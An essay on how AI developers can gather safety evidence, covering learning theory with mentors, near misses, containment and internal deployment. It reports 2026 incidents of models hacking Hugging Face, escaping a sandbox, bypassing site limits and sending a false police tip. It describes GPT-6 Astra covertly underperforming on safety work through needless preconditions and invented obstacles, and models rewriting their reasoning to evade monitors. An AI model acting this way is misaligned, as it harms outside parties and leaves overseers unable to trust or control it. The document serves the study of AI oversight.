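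The assistant could instead act only when all the remaining rules agree and otherwise ask someone who knows the answer. It would then make no errors instead of ten, and it would ask at most 1,023 questions, because each question eliminates at least one wrong rule. The method works only if the correct rule is on the list and the person always answers correctly.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for learners that may decline to answer. For any α between 0 and 1, a learner making *T* predictions can face circumstances in which it must either err about *T*^α times or decline about *T*^(1−α) times. Ignoring constant factors, a learner may have to decline 100,000 times to make fewer than ten errors in a million predictions.

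A learner that can't ask for help may have no good option. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can find out which is which only by taking one of them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore thoroughly, with a guarantee that they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They proved that if the real environment offers no course of action that brings nearly perfect reward forever, any event that such an agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible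 for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

The proof depends on the agent never being able to rule out that trying something once more will bring perfect reward from then on, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at a dangerous action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He was right not to try, but this meant he could never settle the question by experiment.

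The theorem undermines a general policy of settling every doubt by trying things out. It doesn't predict that any particular release will end badly, because it concerns unlimited time and no AI developer sets out to try everything. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops needing one, provided the mentor can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

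Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how much help such a learner needs. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it throughout. They first proved that a learner who asks about a shrinking share of decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In that worst case, an answer about one kind of situation gives no information about the others, so the learner has to guess in most of them.

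They then showed that the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often, under these assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.
- The learner can tell how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.
- The learner knows a class of possible policies that contains the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn when errors aren't fatal.

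The 2025 paper extends this to environments where actions have permanent effects. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly remains a major unsolved problem. The learner also needs a great deal of help. If ten numbers describe each situation, their formula, ignoring constant factors, allows for roughly 530,000 questions in a million decisions.

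The assumption that a mentor is available is probably the hardest to meet for the most capable models. A user can tell the coding assistant whether to delete a file, but it is unclear who could judge the safety of a plan too complex for any person to understand.

A learner without a mentor can still decline to act, which is always safe but gives it no information. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied a learner that has a policy that works well in familiar situations and faces limited gains but potentially unlimited losses. They found that a cautious learner can do well in the long run if its situations come at random from a fixed distribution and similar situations have similar results. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, there is no safe way to explore, and the learner should always decline. A small change to a well-understood model may resemble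 the first case, while a model with abilities that nobody has dealt with before is closer to the second.

### The dispute over first critical tries

Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets one shot at superintelligence combines two of the objections: people can't learn from a failure that kills them, and what they learn from safe systems may not hold for dangerous ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he thinks ordinary human science could solve the alignment problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that researchers won't have either.

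Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is mostly about why preparation may not be enough. NASA tested the Mars Observer on the ground, had experience from earlier missions and understood the relevant physics extremely well. It still lost contact with the spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, accumulated in the feed lines and exploded. The ground tests hadn't reproduced 11 months in space. Yudkowsky expects the change from weak AI to superintelligence to be far larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood the physics of its spacecraft.

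Carlsmith accepts that there could be a *first critical try*, which he ties to the first time AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He stresses that this doesn't show how likely failure is, and that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had worked on similar problems where failure was less serious. For him, the main question is whether developers can learn enough about an AI's motives while failure is still less serious. He especially worries that AI systems might work against their attempts to do so.

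The two positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Comments on Yudkowsky's essay quote Christiano as accusing him of moving between two claims: that the critical attempt has to succeed, and that nobody can learn anything before it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has only ever denied that people will learn *enough*. One commenter observes that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply, and that the essay doesn't settle it.

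Careful people can fail at a first attempt, as with the Mars Observer, or succeed, as with the moon landing. We can't get a probability for AI from either case. But the possibility of success isn't enough to justify going ahead, because being unsure how much of the evidence will carry over is itself a reason not to stake everything on it.

### Near misses

Developers can sometimes test for catastrophe risk with less danger by counting events that could lead to a catastrophe but usually don't. Suppose engineers know that no more than one such event in 100 becomes a catastrophe. To show that the catastrophe risk is below 1 in 10,000, the developer then only has to show that these events occur in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. That takes about 300 trials without an event, instead of 30,000 without a catastrophe. If the catastrophe risk is in fact 1 in 10,000, an event will probably occur during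 the 300 trials, but there is only about a 1% chance that it will be a catastrophe. If the developer instead ran 30,000 trials without watching for these events, the chance of a catastrophe would be 95%.

This reasoning depends on the figure of one in 100. The developer can't measure it by waiting for catastrophes, so it has to derive the figure from an understanding of what stops a near miss from getting worse. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say in a footnote that people may be able to detect close calls but are unlikely to observe the exact probability of disaster. Their models also leave out what someone learns from a bad experience that isn't fatal, such as becoming more careful about food after serious food poisoning. They consider this a promising subject for future work.

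To be useful evidence, near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. This is plausible for accidents, such as when OpenAI's long-running model issued a shutdown command that happened to time out. A fix that made such commands rarer would probably reduce the danger too. But a model that waits to take control until it is likely to succeed will produce few near misses. A period without near misses is therefore weak evidence against scheming, while even one clear attempt to take control would be very strong evidence for it.

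### Gradual growth in capability

If AI systems improve in small steps, some may misbehave before they can do lasting harm. Sam Marks, in a remark quoted in the same comments, suggests that systems may try to deceive people before they are good enough at it, which would leave time to study the behaviour. Carlsmith notes that the power to take over is a matter of degree. A system with a small chance of success might try anyway and fail, and people could learn from that.

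For this to help, the dangerous tendency has to appear before the ability to act on it or conceal it, and people have to learn faster than the systems change. Yudkowsky answers the appeal to gradual progress with the German invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France didn't have time to study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next one arrived. If a developer needs six months to understand a failure and releases a new generation every two months, it will apply the lesson to a model three generations later.

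In the incidents of 2026, models broke into other organisations' systems and tried to plant malicious code. It is mildly encouraging that these bad tendencies appeared while people could still stop the models and repair the damage. However, the people running the tests sometimes took weeks or months to notice, which is less encouraging.

### Containment that keeps failures survivable

A developer can also try to turn a high-stakes situation into a low-stakes one. It can limit what a model can reach, which reduces Christiano's ρ, or stop and correct the model sooner, which reduces his *k*. Carlsmith applies the idea to the whole world and argues that people should try to ensure that no single AI system could ever take over, even if it tried.

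Layers of containment also allow safer testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. The developer can test each safeguard with about 3,000 imitation attacks while the other stays on. This is far easier and safer than observing 3 million real attacks.

But if the second safeguard fails in one of every ten cases that defeat the first, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often. Testing them separately wouldn't reveal this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares methods for making AI safe and warns that catastrophic risk is much higher than it seems if the methods tend to fail in the same circumstances. For example, nearly all the methods it reviews depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. To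 check for shared weaknesses, the developer has to attack both safeguards at once in a setting where getting past both does no harm.

Carlsmith sees a related weakness in using AI systems to restrain one another. This may prevent any one of them from taking over, but they could have enough power to do so if they cooperated. Preventing them from coordinating might work for moderately superhuman systems, but he thinks it would be difficult with much more intelligent ones.

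Designers can also misjudge how much harm a trial could do. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths. A developer that calls a trial survivable needs a worst-case estimate with a large margin for error, made by someone other than the people who want to run the trial.

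### Learning from weaker systems

The remaining option is to study dangerous behaviour in models too weak to do much damage. Hubinger recommends using *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. Because researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether a fix removes it or merely hides it, which is often impossible with a model whose aims are unknown. He expects the best evidence for future training methods to come from careful tests on model organisms beforehand, because developers may be unable to evaluate the finished model reliably.

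This is much safer than releasing a dangerous model, and it lets researchers answer some questions that they couldn't answer from ordinary use. But a flaw they build into a model may be easier to find or remove than one that develops by itself, and a method that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with ten dollars and a billion.

Developers can partly test whether lessons carry over to new models. Before examining each one, they could write down which fixes they expect to work on it and how well, and then publish the results. Repeated wrong predictions would be a strong reason to stop. Correct predictions would be encouraging, but ten successes in a row would still leave about an 8% chance that the next attempt fails, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for software. That risk may be acceptable for a coding assistant with backups, but it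 is far too high for a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

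## When the most capable systems run inside the companies

The most capable models now do much of their work out of public view. They write their developer's code, run its experiments and help build the next models. Some people who worry about this could reasonably doubt that deployment evidence will stay useful. Public conversations are a poor guide to how a model behaves as a researcher. Only employees are in a position to see it fail in that role, and they may not notice, because bad research can look like bad luck. A model that gets out of the company's systems can still harm people outside it. Internal deployment would then carry much of the risk of harm that comes with real use while producing little of the useful evidence.

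### What public traffic leaves out

AI companies now use their models much more for internal work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in about six months, and that by June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Models also have more access inside a company. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

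Suppose a developer wants to use public traffic to check whether a fix has stopped a model from quietly doing poor work on safety research. If 100 of every million public requests involve such research, a million requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3% on safety research. A model that failed on 0.25% of safety research requests would still have a 78% chance of showing no failures in that sample.

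This is a good reason to distrust public traffic as evidence about research work, but not to distrust deployment evidence in general, because the company can directly study its employees' requests, which are the important uses. The harder problem is that employees make many short coding requests but run far fewer long research projects. A company that completed 300 long research projects without noticing any sabotage could rule out only sabotage rates above 1%, or above 10% if it would notice just one case in ten.

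### Harm to people outside

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, leaves little doubt that internal models can harm outsiders. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's models gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters and downloaded private source code. The models did much of this within 13 hours.

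OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. It says a research model used only inside OpenAI was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month, was also involved. GPT-6 Astra was not, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this sort of harm is like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers.

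The models were taking a test of their hacking ability, so the break-in is evidence more about internal testing than internal deployment. The same is true of most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company found Claude models taking four kinds of action on real websites: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting past a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the real-world impact was minimal.

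At least one case did come from practical work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Mythos 5, while working for an Anthropic researcher, found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. It used one to query the agency's database without paying.

The case that drew the most attention involved a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a tip. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't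 trying to deceive anyone.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic was lucky, because it did nothing to stop the tip and found it only on 28 September. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Nobody there had agreed to take part in a test of Haiku 4.5. The model was already a public product, so keeping the most powerful models away from the public would not have prevented the incident.

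### How long failures went unnoticed

A customer usually complains when a coding assistant deletes their files, but an automated test that strays onto a stranger's website may have no user watching it. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in began with an alert about other activity by the models, which had also tampered with OpenAI's own research systems and read nearly 1,000 passwords and keys stored there.

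Other incidents took longer to discover. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into a third party's machine during a hacking exercise, collected login details and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic found three similar incidents when it began reviewing transcripts in July. OpenAI noticed its September sandbox escape much faster, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

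| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine | January | By 9 September |
| Three other Claude models attack real systems | From April | From 23 July |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

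A company that keeps full transcripts can still learn from a failure it discovers eight months late, but during those months the organisation that Opus 4.6 broke into did not know that it should change its passwords.

The last row is encouraging because by September OpenAI had monitors running during training, while Anthropic found its earlier incidents by searching old records. But the table can include only incidents that someone found and disclosed. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects leading companies have had others. Anthropic expects to report more cases as it searches more transcripts, including those of its employees' work.

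### Research that quietly goes badly

An escape leaves a trace, such as a connection to an outside computer, but poor research may leave nothing unusual to find. A model could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards unproductive work. Because the researchers don't know the right answer in advance, they might blame the idea rather than the model.

OpenAI found a milder version of this in GPT-6 Astra. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company first noticed the problem on 20 August 2026, when researchers complained that Astra kept adding unnecessary preconditions to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's monitors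 had not flagged most of these sessions as misaligned.

To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. It scored the work against a list of items that Astra couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

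OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what explained the gap:

| Runs counted | Gap in items completed |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that looks for a stated decision to withhold help would therefore have missed nearly all of the covert cases. A monitor that flags every ethical doubt would catch many more, but it would also interrupt a lot of honest work. In employees' everyday use of Codex, ethical doubts appeared in 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety tasks, about 32 times as often as a stated decision to withhold help without telling the user.

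Those stated decisions occurred in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. A company would need roughly 14,000 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The matched tasks require far fewer samples. About 490 scored items of each kind would be enough to detect a drop from 16% to 10%, or somewhat more because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. But OpenAI knew to build those tasks only because its researchers had noticed something wrong in their work.

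The motive is uncertain. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and its simplest explanation is excessive caution, since telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Many of the tasks involved unpleasant-sounding work, such as training a model to evade monitors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that a well-aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. That seems right, and the motive hardly matters to someone testing whether a fix works, because a researcher who gets a secretly half-finished experiment may abandon a good fix that appears to have failed.

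OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause either. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. One of the automated graders used at that stage sometimes scored covert underperformance higher than an open refusal or finished work. The gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted from the final model the changes produced by one training dataset. Neither result identifies the cause, and the subtraction isn't part of normal training. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This is a related fault, so OpenAI has little reason to assume that the problem will go away by itself.

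Internal use did provide evidence here, since employees noticed the failure two weeks before OpenAI announced Astra's public release on 3 September. They noticed it largely because they could compare Astra with an alternative. A company could make such comparisons routine by randomly assigning some research requests to an older model and having people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. It could also include problems that a researcher has already solved, which would make it easy to check a model's claim that something is impossible.

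Outsiders noticed too. In September a user called keltan, who works for MIRI, described Astra making subtle mistakes in videos about AI risk but not in work for a youth arts charity. This is only an anecdote from someone who admits to disliking OpenAI, but it came about two months before OpenAI published its findings. No outsider could have supplied it if Astra had stayed inside the company.

If a model skews an experiment and the developer uses the result to train the next model, rolling back to an older model for research also does not remove the error. The problem is worse when the experiment was meant to test a fix, because the evidence about the fix then comes partly from the kind of system under suspicion. A developer needs a record of which results each model contributed to, so that it can repeat the important experiments with people or a different model.

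### Watching, limiting and stopping

But internal use has advantages. The company knows who is using the model and what they asked for, it can question them afterwards, and it can withdraw access without breaking a promise to a customer, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also says it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, to check that those systems can still contain them.

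Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work.

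September's escape tested this system. A model in training got past OpenAI's network barriers through a misconfiguration of DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research job's model from generating output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

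If everything works as planned, the longest delay between a serious concern and a shutdown should now be about an hour, with up to 30 minutes to raise the alert and up to 30 more to decide whether it is real. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face break-in but might be too slow for a faster model, so the next improvement probably has to be automatic shutdown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was also developing automatic shutdowns.

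The companies have also shown that they will stop, even when stopping is expensive and no law requires it. Besides the 11 days in September, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. These cases are evidence against the claim that a company can't interrupt its own most valuable systems.

Monitoring is a weaker part of the reply, because a company can stop only what it notices. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a test of whether models could alter their written reasoning when instructed to. In one range of lengths, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only actions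 and no written reasoning.

This makes good monitoring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, monitors raised about half as many serious warnings about Astra as about GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the two models may have misbehaved equally often while the monitors noticed 80% of Sol's failures and only 40% of Astra's. Tests that count what a model did, rather than what it wrote, leave less of this doubt. In one that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, Sol without safeguards went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is better evidence of improvement, but a model may recognise that kind of test, and the test covers only a failure that OpenAI already knew about.

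The monitors can also have ordinary flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

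Even with perfect monitoring, people would still disagree about what the evidence is for. thezvi argues that iterative development can work when a company uses failures to find the underlying problem, but that a company that only patches each symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". A company that wants to know whether its retraining succeeded therefore has to count a model's failed escape attempts as well as its successful ones.

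### Giving up the live internet

The simplest way to protect strangers is to keep models off the internet. In October, Anthropic extended its restriction on internet access, which had covered some cybersecurity and other high-risk tests, to all its internal evaluations. It dropped some public benchmarks and moved others offline. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. UK AISI had made a similar change earlier, so three of the organisations best placed to observe these models on the real web have stopped doing so in at least part of their work.

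An offline model cannot send a false tip to the police, but its developer learns less about what it would do on a real site. Anthropic's cases arose from details that a test designer probably wouldn't invent. One model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load. Another found that a university server would send it any file it asked for, including the server's own code, and used a flaw in that code to run commands. Haiku 4.5 submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A simplified copy of the web would probably have had a practice form that loaded and a confirmation page where the model expected one.

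Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic will keep the restriction until it has confirmed that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. This is hard to confirm offline. When Anthropic tested the new safeguards on the cases it had reported, they blocked every one, but it already understood those cases. Anthropic will eventually have to let a model visit unfamiliar websites to find out how the safeguards handle them.

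Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, and OpenAI's employees can still connect models to the internet for practical work. The risk has therefore shrunk, but it has also moved, because a model may now first use the live web while working for an employee or a customer instead of in a test. This could be an improvement if employees use the model first, since their sessions are monitored and they can notice when something looks wrong, but it would be worse than before if customers did.

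Developers could gather some evidence between these extremes. They could let models read live pages but block them from submitting forms, which would have stopped the false tip, though probably not the database queries. They could also pay the owners of real websites to let models make mistakes there, so that the sites would be as messy as any others but the owners would have agreed to the risk. Neither approach would cover the whole web, but both would preserve some realism without exposing the Philadelphia police to the models' mistakes.

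### What outsiders can check

Three American states have passed laws that mention internal use. In July, Transformer described California's SB 53, the only one then in effect, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027. Both laws use almost the same wording to require a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and to consider whether its safeguards are adequate before it uses a model extensively inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of the resulting public documents.

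California also requires the largest developers to report on internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They send the reports privately to the governor's emergency services office, where one AI science advisor reviews them. The office can't order a company to change anything. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies fought that provision and lawmakers removed it. Under Illinois's SB 315, outside auditors will begin checking in January 2028 whether companies follow their own safety plans, but they won't assess whether the plans are adequate.

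None of this would let an outsider judge whether a fix worked. The laws don't require a company to publish how many internal sessions it ran while the fix was unproven, how many failures it noticed or how many its monitors probably missed. They may not even require it to report a major failure. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy researcher, wrote that the Hugging Face break-in apparently would not have been reportable under any of the three laws. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from what the companies chose to publish and from the organisations their models reached.

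Voluntary access for outside researchers has produced more information, but with conditions. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitors but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months.

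Two of the claims Apollo will examine affect how much internal evidence is worth: that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it gives the evaluators less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Even so, it shows that a company can have outsiders look for failures in a model the public can't use, and lawmakers could require companies to do so.

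### Whether to keep the strongest models inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some internal models had given misleading explanations intended to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits what OpenAI has published about Astra.

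Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from its ordinary mistakes and from customers who want to misuse it, but would do much less to prevent the harms described here. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in supports this. An internal-only policy would also remove outside users such as keltan, while the model would still do the research in which its failures are hardest to see. If the company then reported fewer problems, nobody outside could tell whether fewer had occurred.

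Another option, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to offer the strongest systems only through particular products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Besides limiting the number of users, this could make it easier to learn whether fixes work, because mathematicians can use software to check a proof line by line and catch a model's poor work. But a good record in mathematics would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it designs a safety experiment, as Astra's uneven performance on nearly identical coding tasks suggests.

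The claim that deployment evidence becomes unusable inside the companies is therefore too broad. If a fix is meant to stop escapes, deletions or other visible actions, a company can learn a lot from closely monitored internal use, and it can now stop most failures sooner than it could with a public release. The claim is much stronger for fixes to covert failures in research, where a clean internal record is weak evidence until the company has measured how often its staff and monitors notice bad work they aren't expecting. Until then, the company would be prudent to give the model only research whose results someone can check without the model's help.
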